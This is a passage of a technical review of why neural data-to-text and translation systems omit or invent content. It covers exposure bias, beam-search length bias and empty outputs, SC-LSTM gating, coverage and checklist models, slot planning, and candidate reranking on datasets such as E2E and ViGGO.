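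One remedy is to feed the model some of its own words during training while still using the human text as the target. The 2015 paper points out a flaw in this method. Suppose the human text is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk". The target for the fifth word is still "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" twice.

*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) looks for a link between exposure bias and hallucination. Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English models on medical texts and tested them on medical texts and four other kinds, including subtitles and the Koran. Bilingual annotators counted translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, one model translated a verse telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use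 machines." Such translations made up 1–2% of the output on medical texts and 33–35% on the other kinds.

Wang and Sennrich measured the probability that a model gave to each word in a correct translation and in an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. Outside the medical domain, the correct translation was clearly more probable only in the first few words. After that, the unrelated sentence was about as probable, so the probabilities did little to bring the output back to the source after a wrong start. On medical texts, the correct translation had a much larger advantage in the first words, which makes a wrong start less likely.

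They then continued training with a method that avoids exposure bias. The model generates four translations of a sentence, and training shifts probability towards those that are closer to the human translation. Hallucinations on non-medical texts fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for another. Exposure bias may therefore contribute, but most of the hallucinations remained. The new method also scores whole sentences instead of single words, which could account for some of the improvement.

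*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) gives evidence against a large effect from exposure bias. In its experiment, a language model continued passages of human text, its own text, human text with the words shuffled, and random words. If mistakes built up, a shuffled passage of 100 tokens should have led to very poor text, but the model continued such passages fairly well. This counts against the idea that one mistake ruins the rest of a text, but it is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the model had no input to be faithful to and a fluent translation can still misrepresent its source.

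Exposure bias can't be the main cause of the E2E omissions. Correcting the data did not change the training method, so any exposure bias in plain TGen remained when its SER fell below 1%. Its test inputs also came from the same domain as its training data, and Wang and Sennrich found few hallucinations on in-domain inputs. Exposure bias may matter more for a generator that has to describe something unfamiliar.

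### Why searching for a probable text can shorten it

When a decoder adds up the logarithms of the word probabilities, every extra word lowers the score, because each logarithm is negative. Suppose that the text so far ends with "It serves English food" and that, because of noisy training data, the model gives a probability of 0.6 to mentioning the price next and 0.4 to skipping it (all the numbers are invented):

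1. To skip the price, the decoder writes "and", with a probability of 0.4. The logarithm is −0.92.
2. To mention it, the decoder writes "for" (0.6), "less" (0.6, since "for under £20" is also possible), "than" (0.99), "£20" (0.95) and "and" (0.9). The product is 0.30 and the sum of the logarithms is −1.19.

Both texts then end with "has a low customer rating", which has about the same probability in each. Greedy decoding picks "for" and mentions the price. A beam search that keeps both texts to the end picks the one without the price, even though the model assigns a total probability of 0.6 to mentioning the price next. That 0.6 is split among several wordings, whereas there is only one way to leave the price out.

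More generally, suppose a share q of the writers skip the price and the rest divide evenly among k wordings. Skipping it is the most probable single choice whenever q is greater than 1/(k + 1). With four wordings, this happens when more than 20% of the writers skip it. The generator can therefore skip the price by default even when most of the writers include it.

A common correction, length normalisation, divides the score by the number of tokens. Suppose the other 20 tokens in the example have a combined score of −6. The version with the price then scores −7.19/25 = −0.29, which is higher than the −6.92/21 = −0.33 for the version without it. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, describes length normalisation as a heuristic that does not fully prevent quality from falling when the beam is very wide.

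Juraska and Walker compared greedy decoding with beam search using ten candidates on three datasets. The table gives the SER for greedy decoding first, then for beam search.

| Model | E2E | ViGGO | MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 1.60% → 2.85% | 1.65% → 0.95% | 1.15% → 1.06% |
| BART-base | 1.97% → 3.39% | 2.70% → 2.02% | 1.18% → 1.12% |
| T5-base | 1.85% → 3.94% | 0.61% → 0.66% | not tested |

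On E2E, beam search made all three models worse and more than doubled the SER of T5-base. On the other datasets it mostly helped. The price example suggests this may be because a more thorough search helps when the most probable texts are complete, but hurts when the training data has made omissions probable. The noise in E2E fits this explanation, as does the SER below 1% that plain TGen achieved with beam search after training on corrected data. But Juraska and Walker did not train their models on corrected data, so this remains a guess.

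Simple length bias probably does not fully explain the E2E results either. Juraska and Walker describe their beam scores as length-weighted, so the search apparently did not rank finished texts by a plain sum of logarithms. However, the search used early stopping, which typically ends it once it has enough finished candidates. This still favors short texts, because they finish first.

### When the most probable output is nothing at all

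In translation, this bias can make an empty output the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, devised a search guaranteed to find a model's most probable translation. A translation's score can only fall as it gets longer, so the search discards any partial translation that scores worse than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable output was the end token alone.

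Beam search with ten candidates never returned an empty translation, and its outputs were about the right length. The translations were good partly because the search failed to find the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences.

Banning empty outputs still left many translations too short. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many were between 30% and 50% of its length. Exact search with length normalisation produced translations of the right length, but its BLEU score was slightly lower than that of ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0).

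No training sentence had an empty translation in the experiments of Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, yet their models had the same problem. They traced it partly to label smoothing, a training technique that gives the correct word a target probability of, say, 0.9 instead of 1. Their German-to-English model shows the effect on a translation of 20 words:

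- Without label smoothing, the average logarithm per word is −0.40, so the translation scores 20 × −0.40 = −8.0. This beats the empty output, at −8.94.
- With label smoothing, the average is −0.51 and the translation scores −10.2. The empty output, at −9.41, now wins.

Even without label smoothing, a very wide beam returned nothing for 43% of the sentences, so there had to be a larger cause. Shi and colleagues traced it to the end token, which is the same for sentences of every length. Because the model can't predict exactly how long a translation should be, it gives the end token some probability at positions where the token never occurred in training. When they gave each sentence length its own end token, the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. The outputs were still only 74% as long as the human translations, so the general bias towards short texts remained.

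Uncertainty about length can by itself lead a model to drop content. For English-to-German translation, Shi and colleagues removed training pairs whose target length was unusual for the length of the source. The share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20% or 1%, depending on how many pairs they removed. The E2E data creates similar uncertainty when some of the texts for an MR cover every slot and others stop early.

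Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute more of the problem to searching for the most probable output. When they drew random samples from translation models instead, the samples were about as long as human translations, while beam search usually produced shorter ones. The models had therefore generally learned the right lengths. On sentences like those in training, 1,000 samples together covered only 16% to 58% of the probability on average, depending on the language pair. When probability is spread so thinly, an empty output can be very rare and still be more probable than any one good translation.

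Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model can give a bad output the highest probability. Suppose an input has 20 equally good outputs, but a share ε of the training examples has one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good output has probability (1 − ε)/20 and each bad one ε/10, so the most probable output is good as long as ε is below 1/3. A scientific abstract could be written in perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ good ways. With the same 10 bad outputs, ε would then have to stay below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

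Shi and colleagues had no empty translations in their data, so this kind of noise can't be the only cause. But the argument explains why the problem is worse for open-ended tasks. The problem also occurs in larger models. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable output of LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Users rarely see these outputs, because most systems for open-ended text choose words by sampling.

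However, sampling would not make a generator trained on noisy restaurant data faithful. If 30% of the training texts omit the price and the model correctly reproduces this rate, 30% of its samples will omit the price too.

### Why restaurant texts leave things out and sports reports make things up

Dušek and colleagues note that work on sports reports, image captions and translation mostly describes additions rather than omissions. They cite over-reliance on familiar word combinations as the likely cause. The same over-reliance could affect restaurant texts, so it does not explain the difference between the tasks, which probably has several other causes.

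The errors reported depend partly on what researchers count as an error. A missing number is usually not a mistake in a basketball report, whereas every missing slot in a restaurant text is. The limits of the E2E script don't fully explain the results, because the hand check of TGen's outputs also found missing slots but no additions.

Human-written sports reports can also contain facts that the reporter knew but the table doesn't show, so a generator trained on them learns to add content that isn't in its input. The table is also harder to read correctly than an E2E input, which has at most eight values to express, most of them from short lists. Ji and colleagues attribute hallucination in data-to-text generation to the gap between structured data and text, and give the example of a report that puts a team's record at 18-4 when the table lists five losses.

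Length may matter as well. An extra fact about Cotto makes the text longer and so lowers its score, while an omission raises it. In translation, however, invented content often replaces the correct content. "Do not drive or use machines" is no longer than a correct translation of the verse, so a search that favours short texts does not penalise it for length. Wang and Sennrich found more hallucinations with wider beams. On non-medical texts, the share of hallucinations rose from 27–28% with greedy decoding to 37–39% with a beam of 50.

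Translation models also leave things out, so the contrast between the tasks is not absolute. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) examines how well language models translate by following a formal grammar. OpenAI's GPT-5 most often erred by choosing the wrong word from the target vocabulary, copying source words unchanged or leaving out necessary words. It had the grammar in its prompt and did not learn the task from thousands of careless human examples, so noise like that in E2E is unlikely to explain these omissions.

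## Can the generator be built to keep track of what it has said?

A plain sequence-to-sequence model keeps no separate record of the slots it has expressed. In 2015, Wen and colleagues built such a record into a network they called a semantically conditioned LSTM (SC-LSTM).

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, generates text one token at a time and carries a vector of memory cells from each token to the next. Gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1, control how much old memory it keeps and how much new information it adds. Wen and colleagues found that an LSTM still omits and repeats slots even when it receives the whole MR at every step. Their earlier system used a hand-written rule to switch a slot off once its placeholder appeared in the text. This rule can't handle a slot that has no placeholder, such as whether a restaurant allows children, so the new network learns when to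 switch slots off.

### A vector of content still to be said

Alongside its memory c, the SC-LSTM carries a vector d. At the start, d has a 1 for each slot-value pair in the MR and a 0 for every other pair. (It also has entries for the type of utterance, such as informing or confirming.) Three things then happen at each step t:

1. The network computes a reading gate r from the latest token w and its own previous state h: rₜ = σ(W_wr wₜ + α W_hr hₜ₋₁). The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so r has one such number for each entry of d. Training sets the weights in W_wr, which respond to single keywords, and in W_hr, which respond to longer phrases. The constant α is 0.5.
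2. It multiplies d by the gate, entry by entry: dₜ = rₜ ⊙ dₜ₋₁.
3. It adds what remains of d to its memory: cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ ĉₜ + tanh(W_dc dₜ). The first two terms are the old memory and the new information, each scaled by its gate, as in any LSTM. The last term is the addition.

The network predicts the next token from this memory, so a slot still in d can make the words for that slot more probable.

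In this example, the entry in d for Cotto's price is 0.98 when the network has written "It serves English". The table shows the entry's value through the next words. All the numbers are invented.

| Latest token | Gate for the price | Price entry in d |
|---|---|---|
| food | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| for | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| less | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| than | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| £20 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| and | 0.99 | 0.03 |

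If the text had instead continued with "and has a low customer rating" while the gate stayed at 0.99, the entry would still be about 0.90 at the full stop.

Since the gate is never above 1, an entry can fall but never rise. This suits a decoder that can't take back what it has written, but it also makes mistakes permanent. If the network has learned to associate "low" with prices, the word "low" in "low customer rating" may close the price gate and remove the price from the record before the text has mentioned it.

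To teach the gates when to close, Wen and colleagues added two penalties to the usual training loss L:

F = L + ‖d_T‖ + Σ η ξ^‖dₜ₊₁ − dₜ‖

The term ‖d_T‖ is the size of what remains in d at the last word. By itself, it would allow a useless solution in which the network closes every gate at the first word. The sum prevents this by heavily penalizing closing several gates in one step. With the paper's constants (η = 0.0001 and ξ = 100), and if the bars mean Euclidean length, closing all seven of Cotto's slots at once adds about 20 to the loss, while closing them one at a time adds about 0.07 in total.

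The penalties shape the gates during training but don't constrain the network as it generates text. It can still pick the end token with 0.90 of the price left in d, because the remaining content only influences the choice of the next word. Wen and colleagues also include the penalties in the score they use to choose among several finished texts.

### Low error rates on small datasets

Wen and colleagues tested the network on two datasets of about 5,000 utterances each, on restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. The inputs were short, with an average of about two slots. These are the slot error rates:

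| Generator | Restaurants | Hotels |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted rules | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM without a reading gate | 1.79% | 1.93% |
| LSTM with the hand-written switching rule | 0.63% | 1.53% |
| SC-LSTM | 0.62% | 0.78% |
| SC-LSTM with two layers | 0.46% | 0.41% |

Keeping some record of what had been said clearly helped. The learned gate was no better than the hand-written rule for restaurants, but it halved the errors for hotels. The table does not include a two-layer network without a gate, so the improvement in the last row may come from the extra layer alone. The handcrafted rules made no errors, but their wording was much less like the human-written texts (a BLEU score of 0.451 for restaurants, against 0.731 for the two-layer network).

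All the neural systems in the table also relied heavily on the same error count to choose the best five of their 20 candidates, so the figures reflect both the network and this filtering. The count also ignores slots without placeholders, which were the reason for learning the gate. The published samples are encouraging for these slots, since the network wrote both "does not allow kids" and "does not allow children" for the same restaurant. But when human judges rated how completely the texts covered the input, the two-layer network scored 2.58 out of 3 and an older network with the switching rule scored 2.53, a difference that was not statistically significant.

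A later comparison was less favourable. Tran and Nguyen (2017), in *Semantic Refinement GRU-based Neural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, ran the SC-LSTM on four domains, next to a GRU, a simpler recurrent network, without a reading gate:

| | Restaurants | Hotels | Laptops | Televisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-LSTM | 0.38% | 3.07% | 0.79% | 2.31% |
| GRU without a reading gate | 1.41% | 2.66% | 1.77% | 2.03% |

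The SC-LSTM did better in two domains and worse in the other two. Since a GRU differs from an LSTM in other ways, this comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. The rate for hotels is about four times what Wen and colleagues reported on the same dataset, which suggests that the results depend a lot on training details.

### Failure on the E2E data

The SC-LSTM did far worse when Dušek and colleagues trained it on the E2E dataset for their study of noisy data. The table compares its results on the original test set with those of a plain sequence-to-sequence model with attention (TGen without its reranker).

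| Generator and training data | Missing | Added | Wrong value | SER | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC-LSTM, original | 18.90% | 2.79% | 9.79% | 31.51% | 39.1 |
| SC-LSTM, cleaned | 17.39% | 3.85% | 8.12% | 29.37% | 38.5 |
| Plain TGen, original | 15.77% | 0.06% | 0.11% | 15.94% | 63.4 |
| Plain TGen, cleaned | 0.56% | 0.20% | 0.21% | 0.97% | 65.9 |

Noisy training data explains very little of the SC-LSTM's failure. Noise could plausibly cause errors. When a worker leaves out the price, the penalty on leftover content still pushes the price gate to close by the end of the text, so the gate may learn to close at unrelated words. But cleaning the data removes this problem, and it lowered the SC-LSTM's error rate by only about two points.

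Dušek and colleagues hypothesise that the main cause is the SC-LSTM's dependence on delexicalisation. In the San Francisco data, placeholders stand in for most values, so a gate can usually close at a single, predictable token. In E2E, only name and near have values that workers copied word for word. For the other six slots, the network has to generate the value itself, and the gate has to detect it in all its wordings, such as "cheap", "less than £20" and "low-priced".

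The high rate of wrong values fits this explanation, since a placeholder can't have the wrong value. The laptop and television datasets also give it some support. Wen, Gašić and colleagues built them for *Multi-domain Neural Network Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) because the restaurant and hotel data had only about 200 distinct combinations of content. The laptop set has about 13,000 distinct inputs and the television set about 7,000, with only one text for each input. Both have more distinct inputs than the original E2E training set, which has 4,862 MRs. The SC-LSTM still worked well on them in Tran and Nguyen's experiment, so varied inputs alone don't make it fail. However, these texts still had placeholders, and the error count again ignored slots that didn't have one.

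Other evidence suggests a more general problem. Plain TGen learned to express the same slots from the same texts, so a network without a reading gate can learn the wording. The SC-LSTM's BLEU score is also very low, at 39. A text with one wrong slot can still score well on BLEU, so this suggests that the network had trouble writing these sentences at all. Part of the reason may be the length of the inputs, which average almost seven slots in the E2E test set. The lack of pretrained word vectors may also have hurt the network. Wen and colleagues had used them, but those supplied with the software covered only about half of the E2E vocabulary, so Dušek and colleagues started from random ones. TGen also started from random vectors, though, so this can't be the full explanation.

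A breakdown of the errors by slot would help to show whether delexicalisation is the cause. If it is, name and near should be almost free of errors, and the other six slots should account for nearly all of them. Dušek and colleagues did not publish such a breakdown. Dependence on placeholders is plausibly part of the explanation, and the experiment is stronger evidence against this particular network than against keeping a record of what has been said.

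Using more placeholders would not easily fix the problem, even for values that do appear verbatim, because placeholders hide information that affects the wording. *Natural Language Generation in Dialogue using Lexicalized and Delexicalized Data* (Sharma, He and colleagues, 2016) found that a generator's sentences became more natural and more grammatical when it was given the actual values as well as placeholders.

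### Recording where the decoder has looked

A network with attention already computes how much weight it gives to each part of the input, and a record can be the running total of these weights. Tu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation*, took the idea from older translation systems, which ticked off each source word as they translated it and stopped when they had ticked off all of them. In a neural model, the record is gradual. In one version, the coverage of source word j after step i is

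C(i, j) = C(i − 1, j) + a(i, j) / Φ(j)

Here a(i, j) is the attention on word j at step i, and Φ(j) is the model's estimate of how many words the translation will need for word j. Suppose a generator for restaurant texts used this method and estimated that the area would need two words. If it put a weight of 0.8 on the area slot while writing one of them, the coverage of the area would rise by 0.4.

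The model uses coverage when it computes the next attention weights, and it learns how to do so during training. If it learns to give less weight to the input it has already covered, the rest of the input gets more, because the weights sum to 1.

Tu and colleagues tested this on Chinese-to-English translation. Two people judged translations of 200 sentences without knowing which system had produced them. The share of source words left untranslated fell from 25.0% to 16.7%, and the share translated more than once fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. These figures are for a more elaborate version, in which a small network updates ten numbers for each source word.

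Coverage doesn't depend on placeholders or exact wording, so it can register a paraphrase or a yes-or-no slot as easily as a name. But it registers only what the decoder has attended to, not whether the text is correct. If the decoder attends to the area slot while writing "city centre", the area counts as covered even though the MR has riverside. Likewise, coverage doesn't distinguish between describing a restaurant as family-friendly and as not family-friendly. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, the ordinary model left out a clause about a basketball team's four wins and eight losses. With coverage, the model wrote "with a team in the period of 4 to 8", which includes the numbers but doesn't convey that they are wins and losses.

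Attention isn't a reliable measure of how much of a word the model has translated. The vector for each source word also contains information about its neighbours, so the decoder can get a word's content by attending to the words next to it. Tu and colleagues tried a training penalty for any gap between a word's total attention and its expected number of translated words, much like the SC-LSTM's penalty on leftover content. The penalty consistently made translations worse. The same weakness matters for methods that estimate coverage from the attention of a model trained without a coverage record.

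### Ticking items off a checklist

Kiddon, Zettlemoyer and Choi (2016), in *Globally Coherent Text Generation with Neural Checklist Models*, wanted a generator that could write a whole recipe without losing track of the ingredients. At each step, their network estimates the probability that the next word is an ordinary word, a first mention of an ingredient or a further mention of one already used. It also compares its current state with the unused ingredients to estimate which of them it is about to mention. It then updates the checklist:

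new entry = old entry + P(first mention) × P(this ingredient)

Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to a first mention and 0.8 to onions. The checklist entry for onions then rises by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. As an entry approaches 1, that ingredient becomes less available for a first mention. Unlike a coverage vector, the checklist does not change when the network attends to an ingredient while generating "stir" or "and".

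The items on the list are learned vectors, not strings, so the network can mark "ribeyes" as mentioned when it writes "steaks". It can also treat a slot such as "has internet: no" as an item. But an entry records only that the network has probably mentioned the item, not that the text has the right value. The recipes show a milder form of this problem, where the network calls both Parmesan and Swiss cheese just "cheese".

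A program that looked for the ingredient names in each recipe produced these results:

| Generator | Share of listed ingredients used | Extra ingredients per recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder without a checklist | 26.9% | 2.0 |
| Checklist, trained without string matching | 38.9% | 1.8 |
| Checklist, trained with string matching | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| Checklist, with rewriting | 83.4% | 0.8 |

During training, a program matched words in the recipes with the ingredient list to mark when the network should tick off each item. Without these labels, the checklist lost most of its advantage, as the third row shows. Training and evaluation both used string matching, which rewards literal mentions and would miss "meat" for pork, but human ratings also improved. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated ingredient use 3.29 without a checklist and 3.80 with one. The version in the last row, which writes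 a recipe, gives more weight to the ingredients it missed and then tries again, scored 3.95, close to the 4.03 for human-written recipes.

Kiddon and colleagues also tried the checklist on Wen and colleagues' restaurant and hotel data. It scored three to four BLEU points higher than the SC-LSTM, but the paper doesn't report slot errors. BLEU only weakly reflects such errors, so this comparison doesn't show which network was more faithful.

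### Following an ordered plan

A generator can work through a list from beginning to end instead of remembering an unordered set. Kedzie and McKeown (2020), in *Controllable Meaning Representation to Text Generation*, did this without changing the network. They put the slots of each training MR in the order the human-written text mentions them, so the network learned to express its input in order. After training, the slot order "name, type, area" gives "Aromi is a coffee shop in the city centre", while "type, area, name" gives "For coffee in the centre of the city, try Aromi".

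A new MR has no text to take the slot order from, so a second, smaller model proposes an order. This planner can use only slots from the MR, can't repeat any and can't stop until it has used them all. The plan is therefore always complete, but the generator may still skip a slot when it turns the plan into a sentence.

The table compares slot error rates for networks trained with slots in random order and those trained to follow a plan. BART is pretrained, while the other two networks learned only from these datasets.

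| Network | E2E, random | E2E, plan | ViGGO, random | ViGGO, plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 2.64% | 0.26% | 12.56% | 1.58% |
| Transformer | 1.06% | 0.00% | 9.62% | 2.70% |
| BART | 0.14% | 0.20% | 1.50% | 0.54% |

Kedzie and McKeown then added short phrases from the training texts as extra examples. By their own count, this brought all three planned versions to 0.00% on E2E, and BART to 0.46% on ViGGO.

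The E2E result is weak evidence about the effect of planning. Kedzie and McKeown had corrected many of the training MRs, and TGen had already reached a 0.03% error rate with cleaned data and a slot-matching script to choose its output. Even without a plan, the extra phrases cut one GRU's error rate from 12.64% to 0.24%. The evidence from ViGGO is stronger, because a plan more than halved the errors of all three networks.

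The most faithful system on ViGGO had a BLEU score of 48.5, lower than the 52.1 of an earlier Transformer with an error rate of 1.60%. Planning probably didn't cause the lower score, since BART scored between 43 and 49 with every ordering of the slots, and the GRU's score rose from 50.2 to 51.8 with a plan.

A network may also fail to follow its plan. When Kedzie and McKeown gave the networks random plans for ViGGO, the Transformer followed the order in only 19% of its outputs and made errors on 28% of slots. BART followed the order in 82% of its outputs and made errors on 2.3% of slots. The planner helps partly because it proposes orders like those in the training texts.

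The method handles paraphrases and yes-or-no slots well, but only because one of the researchers spent about two weeks writing rules to find them. Templates expanded these to about 25,000 rules for E2E and 1,500 for ViGGO, with variants such as "not kid-friendly" and "non kid-friendly". The researchers used the rules to order the training slots, find errors in the training MRs and make a first count of errors in the outputs, which they then checked by hand. They also used the rules to choose each output from the beam search candidates, with or without a plan, so the error rates in the table partly reflect that selection.

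## Does choosing among several candidates help?

Several of the systems described so far, including Kedzie and McKeown's, use over-generation and reranking. A generator writes several complete texts for one input, and a reranker picks one of them by a criterion other than the generator's own probability. The network doesn't have to change. Every candidate has already reached its end token, so the reranker can treat a missing slot as an omission rather than as one that may still appear.

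### How TGen picks a candidate

TGen, the generator from *Sequence-to-Sequence Generation for Spoken Dialogue via Deep Syntax Trees and Strings*, pairs a plain sequence-to-sequence model with a classifier. The classifier reads a finished candidate and predicts, for every slot-value pair in the training data, whether the text expresses it. These predictions form a vector of ones and zeros, and a second vector marks the pairs that are in the MR. The number of entries in which the two vectors differ is the Hamming distance, H. TGen outputs the candidate with the highest score:

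score = log P(text | MR) − 100 × H

Suppose the beam for the Cotto MR holds two candidates (the numbers are invented). Both mention the name, area, landmark, type, food and rating, but only the second mentions the price, worded as "under £20".

| Candidate | Log-probability | H | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the price | −5.1 | 1 | −105.1 |
| With the price | −6.3 | 0 | −6.3 |

By probability alone, the first candidate would win. The reranker picks the second.

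Now suppose that "under £20" was rare in the classifier's training data, and the classifier fails to recognise it as a price. The complete candidate then also has H = 1 and scores −106.3. Both candidates now receive the same penalty, so this one mistake reverses the choice, and the incomplete candidate scores higher by 1.2.

With a weight of 100, log-probability hardly matters except between candidates with the same H. A text with one extra mismatch would have to be e¹⁰⁰ times as probable to be chosen. A wrong value usually adds 200 to the penalty, because the right pair is missing and a wrong one is present. Repetition adds no penalty, since the vector records only whether a pair occurs.

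### What reranking achieved

Dušek and Jurčíček first tested TGen on BAGEL, which has only 202 MRs with two texts each. They counted wrong, missing and repeated information by hand in 42 outputs. They also tested a version in which the network writes a syntax tree and a separate program turns the tree into a sentence.

| Decoding | Errors, sentences written directly | Errors, sentences from trees |
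|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 37 | 20 |
| Beam search, 100 candidates | 32 | 28 |
| Reranking, 5 candidates | 27 | 24 |
| Reranking, 10 candidates | 21 | 25 |
| Reranking, 100 candidates | 19 | 19 |

When the network wrote sentences directly, reranking roughly halved the errors compared with greedy decoding. Most of the gain came with the first ten candidates, and another ninety removed only two more errors. For the French restaurant that the generator had called Italian, the reranker found a candidate with "french food". When the network generated trees, beam search added errors, and reranking removed little more than those added errors. The sample is small, so differences of a few errors mean little. Even the best versions made almost one error for every two sentences.

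The E2E results are more informative, because Dušek and colleagues kept the generator fixed in their study of noisy data and changed only the reranker. One version used the learned classifier. Another used the slot-matching script, which also graded the outputs. These are the slot error rates:

| Training data | Test set | No reranker | Learned classifier | Slot matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 15.94% | 4.27% | 1.80% |
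| Cleaned | Original | 0.97% | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| Original | Cleaned | 10.31% | 4.05% | 2.24% |
| Cleaned | Cleaned | 1.72% | 0.87% | 0.70% |

The last column shows roughly the best that any reranker could do with these candidates. The slot matcher picks the candidate with the fewest errors by its own count, so if its pick still has errors, every other candidate in the beam has at least as many. In the first row, the learned classifier removed 11.7 points of error. A perfect reranker could have removed about 2.5 more, leaving 1.8 points that no choice among these candidates could remove.

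Selecting among candidates can't replace clean training data, because a generator that has learned to leave out the price will sometimes leave it out of every candidate in the beam. Plain TGen trained on cleaned data had an SER of 0.97% on the original test set, compared with 1.80% for the slot matcher with the original training data.

Selection improves a generator trained on clean data. Selecting with the learned classifier removed 88% of the remaining errors on the original test set and about half on the cleaned one, where the inputs are more varied. A better classifier would hardly help on the cleaned set, since 0.70 of the 0.87 points of error left after selection are errors that selecting with the slot matcher couldn't avoid either.

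Clean data may also improve the classifier, which learns from the same pairs of MR and text as the generator. If many texts lack a price that their MR contains, the classifier may learn to predict a price for texts that don't mention one. On the original test set, the classifier achieved 83% of the slot matcher's reduction in errors when trained on the original data and 90% when trained on the cleaned data. This modest difference fits the explanation.

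### Other ways to judge a candidate

TGen's classifier needs no hand-written patterns, unlike a slot matcher, but it can recognize only the slot-value pairs in its training data. It can't detect an invented fact that doesn't match any slot.

Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, trained a more general judge, which they call a semantic fidelity classifier. It starts from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, reads the input and the text together, and assigns one of five labels: accurate, omission, repetition, hallucination or value error. No one had to label examples by hand, because a program made the faulty ones from the training texts:

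- For an omission, it deleted the shortest sentence.
- For a repetition, it copied a sentence to another place in the text.
- For a hallucination, it inserted a sentence from a different text.
- For a value error, it replaced a value with another value from the same input.

DataTuner produces five candidates by beam search and moves those its classifier labels accurate to the top. Within each group, it ranks candidates by the generator's probability. The table shows the share of accurate outputs without and with this step, first as judged by crowd workers on 150 texts per dataset, then as judged by the classifier itself.

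| Dataset | Crowd workers | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG (RDF triples) | 80.0% → 84.0% | 81.4% → 91.7% |
| LDC2017T10 (graphs of sentence meaning) | 77.3% → 78.0% | 70.5% → 81.8% |
| Cleaned E2E | 90.7% → 92.0% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| ViGGO | 82.7% → 86.0% | 92.8% → 97.2% |

After reranking, crowd workers judged more texts accurate on all four datasets, but only 14 more out of 600 in total. The classifier's figures rose much more on WebNLG and LDC2017T10, as one would expect when the same classifier selects the outputs and scores them. On ViGGO, however, the share of outputs that a hand-written slot aligner rated accurate fell from 82.3% to 74.5%.

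The artificial errors are probably easier to spot than real ones. The classifier achieved a macro-F1 of 97–98% on them, but it agreed with expert labels on only 87.5% to 92.5% of real texts. The hand-written rules agreed with the experts less often, on 73.3% to 88.3%. Harkous and colleagues deliberately included many texts on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary outputs.

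A general entailment model, such as the one Dušek and Kasner use for evaluation, could do the same job without training on the domain.

A different approach is to ask how well a reader could recover the input from the text. Shen, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatically Informative Text Generation*, trained a second model, the listener, to predict the value of each slot from a finished text. They chose the candidate with the highest value of

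L(input | text)^λ × S(text | input)^(1 − λ)

Here S is the generator's probability, L is the listener's probability for the correct slot values, and λ sets the balance between them. For the two Cotto candidates, suppose that L is 0.9 for the complete text and 0.3 for the other, because that text doesn't state the price. The complete text then scores higher if λ is above about 0.52.

Unlike TGen's yes-or-no vector, this score reflects the listener's confidence. But the listener can guess a value correctly even when the text omits it. If most coffee shops with low ratings are cheap, it may infer the price from the rating, and leaving out the price will barely lower the score. L also covers only the slots in the input, so adding "family-friendly" to the text doesn't lower the score as long as the other values remain clear.

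On E2E, this method raised the BLEU score from 66.5 to 68.6. A combination of two ordinary generators scored only 65.9, so the gain did not come just from using two models. Shen and colleagues didn't report slot errors, but they measured how often each slot's value appeared word for word in the text, and this rate rose for every slot they examined. In one example, the ordinary generator left out a coffee shop's food, price and rating, while the new method chose a text that included all seven slots.

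### Semantic control in the E2E competition

The competition allows a comparison across many more systems. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018), in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, reported that the sequence-to-sequence systems that reranked their outputs by correctness scored high on overall quality, while those that did not filled the bottom two of five groups. "High" is a little generous, since some of the reranked systems finished around twelfth of 21, but the separation is clear. It also appears in the share of outputs that covered the input perfectly, which Dušek and colleagues gave in their full report:

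| Sequence-to-sequence system | How it selects | Crowd workers | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GONG | Classifier | 74% | 92% |
| SLUG | Slot aligner | 74% | 91% |
| SLUG-ALT | Slot aligner | 70% | 78% |
| TGen | Classifier | 69% | 79% |
| TNT1 | Classifier | 66% | 73% |
| TNT2 | Classifier | 62% | 71% |
| NLE | Classifier | 59% | 63% |
| HARV | Attention weights | 53% | 54% |
| ADAPT | Probability only | 51% | 50% |
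| TR1 | Probability only | 51% | 48% |
| ZHANG | Probability only | 43% | 27% |
| CHEN | Probability only | 27% | 11% |
| SHEFF2 | Probability only | 26% | 5% |

Every system that reranked for content did better on both measures than every system that didn't. ZHANG and CHEN had some semantic control, because they modified the attention mechanism to encourage coverage, but this was evidently not enough to match the systems that reranked.

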